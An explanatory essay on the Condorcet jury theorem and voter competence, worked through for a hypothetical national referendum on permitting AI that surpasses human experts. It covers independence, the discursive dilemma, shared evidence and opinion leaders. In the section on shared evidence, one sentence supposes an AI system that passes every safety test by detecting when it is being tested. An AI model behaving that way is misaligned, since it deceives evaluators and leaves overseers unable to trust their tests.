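# Voter competence and the Condorcet jury theorem on unprecedented technical questions

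## What does the Condorcet jury theorem say?

The Condorcet jury theorem is a mathematical result about majority votes. Roughly, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and the majority of a very large electorate is almost certain to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the theorem in 1785, and some political philosophers now use it to argue that democracies tend to decide well. A hard case for that argument is a yes-or-no national referendum on whether to permit the training of AI that exceeds human experts at nearly all tasks.

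The question is technical because the better answer depends on facts about machine learning, computer security and economics that few voters can check for themselves, such as whether the developers could keep control of such a system and how it would affect wages. It is also unprecedented, meaning that there are no similar earlier cases from which anyone could calculate voters' error rates. A weather forecaster has a record of thousands of days, and a court can look back at convictions that later evidence overturned, but no country has yet lived with a machine that outdoes its experts at nearly everything. Such a machine would very probably be transformative AI, which is AI that would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

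### The conditions

The theorem applies to a choice between two alternatives, exactly one of which is correct, meaning right or better by a standard that does not depend on the vote. We assume for now, without arguing for it, that "permit" or "forbid" can be correct in this sense. Everyone votes, and the alternative with more votes wins.

Competence is the probability that a voter chooses the correct alternative. The classical theorem assumes that every voter has the same competence, which is above 1/2. Independence means that learning whether one voter was right does not change the probability that another was right. A secret ballot does not guarantee independence, since two people who have never met can make the same mistake after reading the same news report.

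Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, state both conditions relative to the "state of the world", which in the referendum is the fact of which alternative is correct. Their version requires a voter to be more likely right than wrong if permission is correct, and also if prohibition is. This is stricter than requiring the voter to be right more often than not overall. Suppose a citizen votes against every new technology, and prohibition is correct in 70 percent of such referendums. This citizen's average competence is 0.7, but their competence is 1 when prohibition is correct and 0 when permission is. Even ten million such citizens would reject every technology they ought to permit.

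The theorem also requires that people vote for the alternative they believe correct, though this condition usually goes unstated. It can fail even when everyone wants the right result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a nine-member jury. One juror believes the defendant guilty, but notices that a single vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case four competent colleagues think the defendant innocent, which is more doubt than the juror had allowed for, so the juror votes to acquit. If all nine reason this way, they acquit a defendant whom all nine believe guilty. This is a small worry in a national referendum, because one vote is so unlikely to decide the result that even a mild preference for voting honestly outweighs the strategic reason.

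### The arithmetic

Let $n$ be the number of voters, an odd number so that there are no ties, and let $p$ be their competence. The probability that the majority is correct is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right. The factor $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability that a particular set of $k$ voters is right and the rest are wrong, and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose that set. The sum runs from the smallest possible majority to unanimity. The formula requires the votes to be independent, because otherwise the individual probabilities can't simply be multiplied together.

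A voter with a competence of 0.6 is right with probability 0.6. Among three such voters, all three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With five voters, the probabilities of five, four and three correct votes are about 0.078, 0.259 and 0.346, so the majority is right with probability of about 0.683.

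Those are modest gains. They become large ones if the group keeps growing. The same formula gives these probabilities of a correct majority:

| Voters | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.49 | Competence 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.519 | 0.481 | 0.317 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.021 |
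| 1,001 | above 0.999 | 0.737 | 0.263 | below 0.001 |
| 10,001 | above 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.023 | below 0.001 |

Dietrich and Spiekermann extend the 0.51 case to 100,000 voters, which they point out is still small for a modern democracy. Although each voter does barely better than a coin toss, the majority is correct with a probability of about 0.99999999987, so the chance that it is wrong is a little over one in ten billion.

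The right-hand half of the table shows the reverse case. If competence is below 1/2, each added pair of voters makes a correct majority less likely, so the best electorate is a single person. At a competence of 0.49, the chance that a majority of 100,000 voters is right is a little over one in ten billion. At exactly 1/2, the majority in a group of any odd size has a 50% chance of being right. With 100,000 voters, raising competence from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore turns near-certain failure into near-certain success, and nobody has an obvious way to measure competence that precisely on an unprecedented question.

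### Why it holds

The behaviour of very large groups follows from the law of large numbers. Over many independent trials with the same probability of success, the share of successes settles close to that probability. Dietrich and Spiekermann compare voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each toss has a 51 percent chance of landing on the correct side, then over enough tosses about 51 percent will be correct, which is a majority.

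How many voters are enough depends on how fast the random scatter shrinks. The standard deviation of the share of correct votes is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 100 voters with a competence of 0.51, it is about five percentage points, much larger than the expected lead of one point over the halfway mark. For 10,000 voters it is half a point. For 100,000 it is about 0.16 of a point, so a wrong majority would require the share to fall more than six standard deviations below its expected value. The majority becomes more reliable because individual errors cancel out, without any voter becoming more competent.

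This accounts for the limit, but it does not show that every enlargement of the group helps. For that there is a separate argument, which imagines adding two voters at a time. Suppose there are $2k+1$ voters already. Two newcomers can change the result only if the existing vote stands at a margin of one. Either the correct side is one vote short and both newcomers are right, or it is one vote ahead and both are wrong. Subtracting the probability of the harmful case from that of the helpful one leaves

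$$P_{2k+3} - P_{2k+1} = \binom{2k+1}{k}\,[p(1-p)]^{k+1}\,(2p-1).$$

Every factor on the right is positive except possibly $2p-1$, which is positive exactly when $p$ is above 1/2. For $k=0$ and $p=0.6$, the expression equals 0.048, which is the increase from 0.600 to 0.648.

### Two conclusions that come apart

The theorem therefore has two conclusions, that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones and that very large groups are, for practical purposes, infallible. People often treat them as one idea, "the wisdom of crowds", but they have different proofs and fail under different conditions.

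When competence varies from person to person, adding voters can make a group less reliable. If an expert with a competence of 0.9 is joined by two colleagues with a competence of 0.6 each, and they decide by majority vote, the committee is right with probability only 0.792. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability that the majority is right still approaches 1 as the group grows, as long as everyone's competence stays above 1/2 by some fixed margin, and even under weaker assumptions about the average. When voters rely on the same evidence, the opposite can happen, with larger groups still more reliable than smaller ones but the probability no longer approaching 1.

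If the theorem's conclusion of infallibility held for actual electorates, a large democracy would practically never choose wrongly between two options. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this prediction plainly fails, and they blame the independence condition. A calculated probability of 0.99999999987 that the majority is right gives more reason to doubt the model's premises than to trust the voters' choice.

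Spiekermann argues in *Jury theorems* that even without infallibility, the increase in reliability as groups get larger is enough to give majority rule strong support. That seems correct, but the support is comparative. An electorate could be more reliable than any smaller group of equally competent citizens and still be wrong one time in three, so a country voting on whether to permit transformative AI could still have a substantial chance of making the wrong decision.

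### What Condorcet thought

Condorcet published the theorem in his 1785 *Essai*, a treatise on applying probability theory to majority decisions. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the first formal proof in 1812. Scholars then forgot the result until Duncan Black rediscovered it in a 1958 book.

Condorcet knew from common sense that requiring a larger majority for conviction makes a tribunal less likely to punish an innocent person, but he wanted to calculate how large the majority should be. The historian Daston (2007), in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, reports that he set the acceptable risk of a false conviction in a just society at about one in 144,768.

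Condorcet did not think that having many voters would be enough to meet such standards. Urken notes in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* that Condorcet repeatedly ranks the competence or "enlightenment" of the voters above every other structural factor in voting. He does so because he thinks it is rational for individuals to accept the authority of the state only if the collective judgment is more likely to be correct than their own. A citizen with a competence of 0.6 has grounds to defer to a majority that is right with probability 0.683, but someone with a competence of 0.9 does not. If the typical voter's competence is below 1/2, hardly anyone has grounds to defer to the majority.

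Condorcet also saw several of the complications that modern researchers study. Urken lists questions from the fourth part of the *Essai*, including how to treat voters who differ in competence, influence one another or act in bad faith.

Condorcet's remedy for low competence was education. In their *Editors' Introduction* to a collection of his political writings, Lukes and Urbinati write that he believed in objective moral truths and expected majorities to find them more often as people became more enlightened. He considered public instruction one of a republic's most important tasks. They also stress that he distrusted knowledge claimed by a few experts and opposed rule by an elite, so he emphasized competence in order to argue for raising everyone's competence.

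### Why epistemic democrats rely on it

Epistemic democracy is the view that democracy's tendency to reach correct decisions is part of what justifies it. Landemore's *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds* defends a version of this view, arguing that majority rule is valuable at least partly because it tends to produce smart decisions under normal political circumstances. The paper traces this line of argument back to Condorcet's theorem.

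The theorem appeals to defenders of democracy because it does not require them to show that ordinary citizens are wise, which would be hard, especially on a technical subject. It requires only that voters be slightly more likely to be right than wrong and that their errors be independent. Under those conditions, a larger electorate is more reliable, though critics of democracy tend to regard its size as a weakness. The theorem also gives the losing side a reason to accept defeat beyond being outnumbered, because the size of the majority is evidence that the losers were mistaken.

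Many people defend democracy on different grounds. Estlund, Waldron and colleagues describe a "received view" on which votes express preferences and a good procedure combines them to please as many people as fairness allows. Others appeal to an equal right to take part in decisions that bind everyone. Philosophers call these defences procedural because they rest on how a society decides and don't claim that it decides correctly. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, sketches one intermediate position, a "judgment democracy" that gives up the independent standard of correctness but still treats a vote as an expression of the citizen's judgment.

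The difference matters when competence is in doubt. Suppose the typical voter in the AI referendum has a competence of 0.49. A procedural defender can still say that citizens have an equal claim to decide what happens to their society, and that this claim includes the right to get it wrong. Someone whose only defence is the jury theorem can no longer defend the vote, because the theorem now gives a reason to let almost anyone else decide, or to toss a coin. Most epistemic democrats hold both kinds of view and would fall back on fairness. But fairness gives no assurance that the country will choose the better alternative, and that assurance is what people worried about transformative AI would most like.

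Hawthorne argues in *Jury Theorems* that supporters of the epistemic defence need to show that there is such a thing as the public good for a vote to get right or wrong, and how democratic institutions could find and carry out policies that promote it. Condorcet's theorem helps only with the second task, because it assumes that a correct alternative exists.

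## Does a vote on a new technology have a correct answer?

Condorcet's theorem applies to the AI referendum only if "permit" or "forbid" is correct before anyone votes. If winning made a side right, every majority would be right by definition and the theorem would be trivial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, correctness also can't depend on how many people vote, how they deliberate or which voting rule they use.

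### Facts and values

Part of the referendum is about facts. Either the developers' safety methods will keep the system under human control or they won't. Either a national ban would hold, or firms would move abroad and train the system there. Nobody may know these answers on polling day, but they exist, and for the most part they don't depend on the vote. (The ban may be a partial exception, since firms might be likelier to obey one that passed with 80 percent than one that scraped through with 51.)

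The rest is about values, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should gain. Imagine two citizens who agree on every forecast, including a 2 percent chance of disaster and otherwise a doubling of national income, with most of the gain going to the technology's owners. They could still disagree about whether to permit the technology, and no further forecast could settle their disagreement. If one of them is right, it is because of a normative fact, meaning a fact about what is good or just, or what ought to be done.

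Disagreement about values does not always matter, though. Suppose the strictest citizens would accept a 0.1 percent risk of disaster and the boldest would accept 5 percent. If the true risk is 30 percent, "forbid" is correct by everyone's standard. If it is 0.01 percent and the benefits are large and widely shared, everyone's standard supports "permit". The correct answer depends on whose values count only when the risk lies between the two thresholds. So a referendum on a very dangerous or very safe technology can have a correct answer even if citizens disagree about how much risk to accept.

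### Muirhead's objection

The political theorist Russell Muirhead, in criticizing Landemore's defence of epistemic democracy, doubts that most political questions have a correct answer. He accepts that democracy is about more than fair procedure, but argues that citizens often disagree about what counts as a problem rather than look to politics for the right answer, and that no single definition of the problem is the right one. In his view, the best decision on a controversial question is often a balance between competing claims, which leaves many people dissatisfied. *Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* (2016) summarizes his position as holding that democracy is valuable for its procedural legitimacy rather than for getting things right.

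The AI referendum seems to support Muirhead's argument. One voter may think it is about catastrophic accidents, another about jobs, and a third about which country will lead. All three could be well informed and still be answering different questions.

Some critics go further and deny that there are any truths about what a state should do. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) answers them with a deliberately thin notion of moral truth, on which it is true that gender discrimination is unjust if gender discrimination is unjust. Few people believe that nothing is just or unjust, so few can reject moral truth in this sense. This argument works against critics who deny all such truths, but it doesn't answer Muirhead, who can agree that some policies are unjust and still think that several balances between safety and growth are acceptable and none is uniquely correct.

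Estlund also asks why a society shouldn't just toss a coin if fairness is all that matters. A coin toss gives everyone equal influence, since no one can affect the result, and it costs far less than a campaign. Most people would find it unacceptable, and Estlund thinks this is because they expect voters' views to be at least somewhat intelligent. *Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* also argues that purely procedural accounts of legitimacy fail. Bovens and Rabinowicz add in *Democracy and Argument* that people on the losing side often accept a vote as legitimate but still call the decision a mistake given the whole community's goals.

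These replies show that people want decisions to respond to reasons, but not that the reasons always favour one side. A court dividing an inheritance should also respond to reasons, but more than one division may be fair.

Landemore herself gives a more practical answer in Knight, Landemore and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable on Epistemic Democracy and its Critics*. She lists possible standards of correctness, including good governance, human rights, social justice and an index of happiness, and says that on empirical matters researchers can check whether the chosen solutions work. This is a fair reply for a tax reform, but it is weaker for transformative AI, where a failed solution might leave no opportunity to try another. On the same panel, Knight, who also defends democracy by its results, warns that "better" is a slippery criterion until someone explains what the decision is better than,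 and in what respect.

### Settling the standard first

Much of this dispute disappears if the question is clear. Dietrich and Spiekermann compare three questions that British voters might have faced about the European Union. Voters asked whether they "prefer" to remain would state a preference, while voters asked whether membership is "better for the UK" would make a judgment that could be mistaken. The actual 2016 question was whether the country "should" remain, and whether that has a correct answer depends on how one reads "should" and on one's theory of ethics. A ballot on whether the country "should" permit advanced AI would have the same ambiguity.

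The theorem also doesn't require moral facts that exist independently of human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that constructivism, the view that people make moral standards through their shared practices or agreements, would be enough. Such a standard is still a fact that voters can get right or wrong, provided that the society constructed it before the decision. Suppose that a year before the referendum, a parliament passes a law under which the state may license a technology only if its yearly risk of killing a thousand people is below one in a million. The voters then have to judge whether the technology meets that limit, which is a factual question even if the limit is arbitrary.

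But a society facing an unprecedented technology may have no such standard. People have had decades to work out what they will tolerate from cars and aircraft. If citizens form their views about acceptable AI risk during the campaign, the campaign and the vote create the standard, so voters had no existing standard to track. The constructivist reply therefore works better for familiar technologies than for new ones.

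### Voters who answer different questions

Even with a clear standard, some citizens will vote for what is best for the country and others for what is best for themselves. If everyone votes out of self-interest, a modified form of the theorem still holds. Each voter tries to identify the alternative that serves their own interest, and can be wrong about it. If voters judge their own interests competently and independently, a large majority tends to choose whatever serves most voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to an invisible hand.

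But what serves most voters may not be best overall. If permitting a technology made 60 percent of citizens slightly richer but destroyed the livelihoods of the other 40 percent, it would serve the majority and might still lower the country's total welfare. People who can't vote, such as foreigners and future generations, aren't counted.

An electorate in which some people vote for the common good and others for their own interest can choose worse than one in which everyone votes on the same basis. Suppose that permitting a technology would benefit 45 percent of citizens, but prohibiting it would be better for the country. Suppose also that 80 percent of those who would gain, and 80 percent of everyone else, correctly judge that prohibition is better for the country. If everyone votes for the common good, permission gets 20 percent of the vote. If everyone votes for their own interest and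 judges it accurately, permission gets 45 percent. But if the 45 percent who would gain vote for their own interest and the other 55 percent vote for the common good, permission gets the 45 percent plus a fifth of the 55 percent, and wins with 56 percent. The country then adopts a policy that harms most of its citizens, although only a fifth of them think it is good for the country. This pattern seems quite likely for a technology with concentrated profits, because people with a lot to gain have the strongest reason to vote for their own interest.

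### When the evidence does not settle the matter

A question can have a correct answer that no one is in a position to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls a question underdetermined when everything that could influence the voters, including all the available evidence, is compatible with either answer. A jury's question can be underdetermined if the witnesses are dead and the remaining evidence is ambiguous. A mathematical conjecture is not underdetermined, because logic alone determines the answer, although mathematicians voting on it can still fail to see it.

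Until someone builds an AI system that exceeds human experts, the evidence about controlling one comes from weaker systems, theory and analogy. Suppose such evidence favours the better alternative four times out of five. A perfect reasoner who had read all of it would then be right with probability 0.8. A hundred million voters relying on the same evidence can't be expected to do better, however well they reason.

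Sometimes the uncertainty never goes away. If a country forbids the technology and the ban holds worldwide, nobody will ever learn whether the safety methods would have worked. Permitting it would reveal more, but possibly through a disaster.

One way around the problem is to define the correct alternative as the one that the available evidence best supports, given a level of acceptable risk, rather than the one that would turn out better. This seems the more sensible standard for a decision about risk. A person who refuses to bet their house at even odds on the roll of a die has chosen well, even if they would have won. The new definition makes the voters' task possible but weakens the guarantee, because a majority that is almost certain to be correct in this sense may still lead the country into a catastrophe that was unlikely on the evidence.

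### One policy against all the others

The wording of the alternatives creates another difficulty, which Estlund calls the disjunction problem. "Permit" covers permission with a licence, with a size limit, with state ownership and so on, and a ballot can group these possibilities in different ways. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with a town choosing between a road bridge and a footbridge. The town could instead vote between a two-lane road bridge with plants and no street lights and every other possible bridge. Even if that exact bridge is the best one, few voters are likely to realise that.

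Suppose a ban and four kinds of licence are equally likely to be the best policy, and each voter picks out the best one with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.15. If the ballot offers licence A against everything else, only 40 percent vote for licence A even when it is best, so it loses. The ban loses in the same way if the ballot offers it against permission in general. The same citizens, with the same knowledge, will almost always reject whichever of the two the ballot singles out, whatever the facts are, so whoever drafts the ballot has a great deal of influence over the result.

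Dietrich and Spiekermann think Estlund overstates the problem, because it arises only when one option is much more specific than the other and it leaves average competence high. In the example, a voter is indeed right 76 percent of the time, averaged over all five possibilities. But this average is not very comforting, because the electorate achieves it by always rejecting the specific option, like a citizen who votes against every new technology.

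A better remedy is to put all five policies on the ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a theorem by Christian List and Robert Goodin for votes among several options in which the one with the most votes wins. Voters need only be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, even if their chance of choosing correctly is below 1/2. Here those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.15, so a large electorate of independent voters would almost certainly choose the best of the five.

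### Voting on the reasons or on the result

Citizens usually decide whether to permit an AI system by making several smaller judgments. Suppose everyone accepts that the system should be permitted only if it is both safe and beneficial. Anna thinks it is both. Ben thinks it is safe but not beneficial, and Carla thinks it is beneficial but not safe. Two of the three think it is safe and two think it is beneficial, but two vote to forbid it. Each person's judgments are consistent, but the majority judgments contradict one another.

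Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) calculates how often it should occur and compares two ways of avoiding it. In a conclusion-based procedure, people vote only on whether to permit the system. In a premise-based procedure, they vote separately on whether it is safe and whether it is beneficial, and the country permits it only if each claim gets a majority.

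Suppose each voter judges each premise correctly with probability 0.6, independently of the other premise and of other voters. If the system is safe and beneficial, a voter will support permitting it only if they judge both premises correctly, which happens with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. In a national vote, about 36 percent would vote to permit it, and the country would almost certainly refuse a technology that it should have allowed. But about 60 percent would judge each premise correctly, so separate votes on whether the system is safe and whether it is beneficial would almost certainly get both right.

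If only one premise is true, "forbid" is correct. A voter then reaches "permit" by being right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, with probability $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. If both are false, the probability is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. These are the chances of a correct decision under each procedure:

| | Both premises true | One true, one false | Both false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
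| Correct alternative | Permit | Forbid | Forbid |
| One voter | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Three voters, conclusion-based | 0.295 | 0.855 | 0.931 |
| Three voters, premise-based | 0.420 | 0.772 | 0.876 |
| Very large electorate, conclusion-based | near 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Very large electorate, premise-based | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

A large electorate that votes directly on permission is right in the last two columns only because it refuses permission in every case. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List compares such a procedure to a diagnostic test that almost always gives the same result.

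For two premises, the problem disappears once voters' competence on each exceeds $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, because a voter is then more likely than not to get both right. This threshold rises with the number of premises, to about 0.87 for five and 0.93 for ten. If permission is correct only when ten separate safety and economic conditions hold, an electorate of quite knowledgeable people would still wrongly refuse it.

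The direction of this bias depends on which side has to meet several conditions, so it does not always work against new technology. Suppose instead that prohibition is correct only if the system is dangerous and a ban would hold. If both premises are true and competence is again 0.6, only 36 percent vote to forbid, and the country almost certainly permits a dangerous system it could have stopped.

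The example also depends heavily on assuming that a voter's two judgments are independent, as List stresses. People who like technology probably tend to think AI is both safe and beneficial, and people who dislike it probably tend to think it is neither. If both premises are true and the correlation between a voter's two judgments is above about 0.58, each voter is more likely than not to get both right, and a direct vote succeeds. If a premise is false, only 40 percent of voters accept it, so "permit" can't reach a majority however strong the correlation. The failure in the table should therefore be read as a warning about what can happen rather than a forecast.

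### When a direct vote does better

Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the conclusion-based procedure can be more accurate when there are few voters, their competence is low and the premises are unlikely to be true. The three-voter rows of the table show why. When one premise is false, a voter can wrongly reject the other and still correctly arrive at "forbid", and direct voting benefits more from these lucky mistakes. If each premise independently has a 50 percent chance of being true, direct voting is right with probability 0.734 and premise-based voting with probability 0.710. Both are less accurate than refusing every proposal without discussion, which would be right with probability 0.75.

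The advantage fades quickly as the group grows. With competence still at 0.6, Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas imply that direct voting does better among three voters if each premise has less than about a 62 percent chance of being true. Among 101 voters, that threshold falls to about 5 percent, and for a national electorate the advantage hardly matters.

Bovens and Rabinowicz also show that the premise-based procedure is never worse if the aim is to be right for the right reasons. The reasons for a decision can affect whether it is later reversed. For example, a country might reject AI because it wrongly thinks the system is unsafe, when the real problem is that the gains would go to very few people. If a better safety test then shows that the system is safe, the country may mistakenly reverse its decision.

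List describes a different situation in which direct voting works better even in very large groups. A space agency's board must decide whether a shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. If something is wrong, each expert may have a better than even chance of noticing, but a less than even chance of identifying the faulty part. Suppose one of five components is faulty. Thirty percent of the experts blame the right one, and 10 percent blame each of the other four. Seventy percent therefore think the shuttle is unsafe, so a direct vote would ground it. If they vote on each component instead, a large majority clears every part and the shuttle is approved to fly.

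The safety of an advanced AI system could well be like that. Many people might correctly judge that something will go wrong while disagreeing about whether it will be theft by criminals, a loss of control or a war. So it could be wise to hold one vote on whether the system is safe and another on whether it is beneficial, rather than splitting safety into a dozen kinds of accident. List advises voting on the propositions that people are more likely than not to judge correctly. This is good advice, but following it requires knowing which propositions those are. Reformers who would give factual questions and value questions to different bodies face the same problem.

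One kind of mistake may also do more harm than the other. When permission requires several conditions to be met, direct voting produces fewer wrongful permissions and more wrongful refusals. Someone who thinks a wrongly permitted AI system could kill millions, while a wrongly refused one would only delay some benefits, could reasonably prefer the direct vote even though it is less accurate overall.

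Finally, people may not answer the separate questions honestly. Ben thinks the system is safe but wants it forbidden, so under the premise-based procedure he has a reason to vote that it is unsafe. Carla has the same reason to vote that it is not beneficial. If both do so, both premises fail and the result is the same as in a direct vote. A single citizen in a national referendum has little to gain from this, but a campaign could tell its supporters to vote "no" on both questions.

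## What if voters share the same evidence and advisers?

Even with a secret ballot, votes are not independent if people have read the same report, watched the same debate or asked the same chatbot for advice. Anything that influences many votes at once is a common cause.

Evidence is the most obvious common cause, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists shared concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat that affect judgment without being evidence about the question. In the AI referendum, the evidence might be a government report on safety tests. Decades of films about robots might have shaped how people read it, and a recession on polling day might incline everyone to reject anything new.

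### The economists and the banks

Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007, after the American housing market has started to fall, whether a recession is coming. The government prevents the advisers from talking to one another and adopts the majority view. But they have all read the same figures, which make the banks look much healthier than they are, so most reasonable economists will wrongly predict growth. Asking another hundred would not help, because they would read the same figures. The advisers might also share a mistaken theory about how financial risks are connected, in which case they could all be wrong even with accurate figures.

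The general point comes from the common cause principle, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated in 1956. If things happen together more often than chance would explain, and none of them influences the others, then they have a common cause. Once we hold that cause fixed, the extra coincidence disappears.

Suppose, for example, that the public evidence about AI has a 0.7 probability of pointing voters toward the right answer, in which case each voter's competence, or probability of being right, is 0.6. It has a 0.3 probability of being misleading, in which case each voter's competence is 0.4. Given the evidence, voters' errors are independent.

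Before we know anything about the evidence or the other votes, each citizen is right with probability 0.54. Suppose we learn that Anna voted correctly. This makes it more likely that the evidence points toward the truth, so the probability that Ben, a stranger to her, is also right rises to about 0.556. If Anna was wrong, Ben's probability falls to about 0.522. Her vote didn't affect his, but we can still learn about his vote from hers. If we already knew that the evidence was misleading, Ben would be right with probability 0.4 whether or not Anna was.

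The correlation between any two votes in this example is only about 0.03, but it matters a great deal in a large electorate.

### Dietrich's dilemma

Votes become independent once the common causes are fixed, so one way to repair Condorcet's theorem is to state its conditions separately for each possible set of circumstances. The resulting conditional jury theorem requires that, in every set of circumstances, voters err independently and all have the same competence, above 1/2. If so, larger groups are more reliable and very large ones are almost infallible, as in the original theorem.

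*The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich 2008) explains why independence and competence are hard to satisfy at once. If the circumstances we condition on include every common cause of the votes, independence is plausible. But voters must then be competent under every possible combination of reports, theories and campaign events, including misleading combinations, on which the typical voter is by definition more often wrong than right. If we leave the evidence out of the circumstances, competence becomes plausible, because people may well be right more often than not over a wide range of questions. But the votes are then dependent, because the evidence voters share varies from question to question.

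Dietrich thinks the conflict between the competence and independence conditions is easy to miss because each sounds reasonable when defended alone. Judges seem competent because they get most criminal cases right. They seem independent if they have seen the same evidence and don't look at one another's ballots, because nothing else connects their errors. But the competence claim is about criminal cases in general, while the independence claim is about one particular case. If an innocent defendant confesses to protect the real murderer, the judges may be independent, but they are probably not competent in that case.

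An observer also can't easily tell which sort of case they are looking at. If the published evidence strongly favours "permit", nearly everyone will vote for it, and average competence will be close to 1 if "permit" is correct and close to 0 if it isn't. To tell which, the observer would already have to know the correct answer, and then the vote would be unnecessary.

### A ceiling on reliability

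Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid the dilemma by weakening the assumption about competence. They still assume that votes are independent given the common causes, but they allow competence to fall below 1/2 in some circumstances. They require only that it exceed 1/2 by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by the same amount. For example, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as one of 0.4.

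The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the result the competence-sensitive jury theorem. Larger groups are still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but they no longer approach certainty. If $p_x$ is the voters' competence in circumstances $x$, the limit is

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_n = \Pr\!\left(p_x > \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12 \Pr\!\left(p_x = \tfrac12\right).$$

As the electorate grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is truth-conducive, plus half the probability that it is neutral. This follows from the law of large numbers, since a huge electorate is almost certainly right when the evidence is truth-conducive, almost certainly wrong when it is misleading, and equally likely to be right or wrong when it is neutral. If voters are competent in all circumstances, the limit is 1, as in the conditional theorem.

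In the example above, the limit is 0.7. The table compares the true probability of a correct majority with the one we would calculate by taking the average competence of 0.54 and wrongly assuming independence:

| Voters | Assuming independence | With shared evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.560 | 0.559 |
| 5 | 0.575 | 0.573 |
| 101 | 0.790 | 0.692 |
| 1,001 | 0.994 | 0.700 |
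| 10,001 | above 0.999 | 0.700 |

Treating voters who share evidence and advisers as independent hardly affects the estimated chance of error for a committee of five. For 1,001 voters, it makes a 30 percent chance of error look like less than 1 percent. The majority is still right 70 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a single voter.

However, nearly all of this improvement comes from the first hundred voters. A random sample of 101 citizens would be right 69.2 percent of the time, and adding the other tens of millions would raise that by less than one percentage point. If the example resembles a real referendum, a fairly small random panel would be about as accurate as the whole electorate, so a defence of universal voting on this question has to rest mostly on fairness.

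Getting better at reading good evidence would not help a large electorate either. If competence under truth-conducive evidence rose from 0.6 to 0.9, a national majority would still be right 70 percent of the time. The majority's accuracy depends on how often the typical voter's competence falls below 1/2. A country could make this happen less often by producing better evidence, or by teaching people to see through the kind of evidence that now misleads them. This is why Dietrich and Spiekermann think their theorem restores the importance of education and deliberation, which seem unnecessary if large crowds are infallible.

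The assumption that high competence is at least as common as low competence is also essential. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which half of all problems are easy, with a voter competence of 0.99, and half are difficult, with a competence of 0.49. A single voter is right 74 percent of the time. A majority of 101 voters is right about 71 percent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 51 percent. For still larger electorates the figure is practically 50 percent, because they get every difficult problem wrong. A country with an excellent record on easy questions might therefore do worse on AI by asking everyone than by asking one citizen at random.

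Evidence about AI could mislead voters. Suppose a system passes every published safety test because it can detect when it is being tested. A citizen who studied the results carefully would then be more likely to vote wrongly than one who ignored them. Evidence could also make AI seem more dangerous than it is, for example if a frightening accident involved a design flaw that newer systems don't have.

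### Local and national influences

Pivato showed that a large electorate can find the correct answer even when votes are correlated, if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows (reviewed in Braha and de Aguiar, 2026, *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*). Covariance can become small in this way when people mainly influence those close to them. Suppose 100 million voters form a million groups of a hundred friends, and friends always vote alike. If each group is right with probability 0.55, independently of the others, the majority is still almost certain to be right, because the result combines a million independent judgments.

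The main danger is a source that reaches the whole country. Braha and de Aguiar's simulations support this. In their model, voters with no information of their own repeatedly imitate or contradict people they meet, while a few committed leaders never change their minds. Networks with a few very well-connected hubs produced stronger correlations between voters and less accurate majorities than networks where influence stayed mostly local. The simulated voters never exchange reasons, so the results don't settle whether discussion is useful.

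### Copying an adviser

Boland, Proschan and Tong studied the simplest case of a national influence in 1989. Karge sets out the model in *Bridging Dependence* (2026). It has one opinion leader, who does not vote. Each voter copies the leader's opinion with probability $\pi$ and otherwise relies on their own judgment, which is correct with probability $p$. Dietrich cites later work on opinion leaders by Estlund and others.

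If the leader is wrong, all the correct votes come from people who think for themselves. Their expected share of the total is $(1-\pi)p$, and this is a majority only if

$$\pi < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

If voters' own competence is 0.55, the threshold share of copiers is 1/11, or about 9 percent. Out of 1,100 voters, 100 would copy a mistaken leader and 55 percent of the other 1,000 would vote correctly, which makes a tie of 550 to 550. One more copier would put the wrong answer ahead. The threshold is about 2 percent when competence is 0.51, 17 percent when it is 0.6 and 29 percent when it is 0.7.

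Karge also calculates that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, copying produces a correlation of $\pi^2$ between two votes. At the threshold of 1/11 this is about 0.008, so the dependence that makes a large electorate fallible could be far too weak to notice by comparing pairs of voters.

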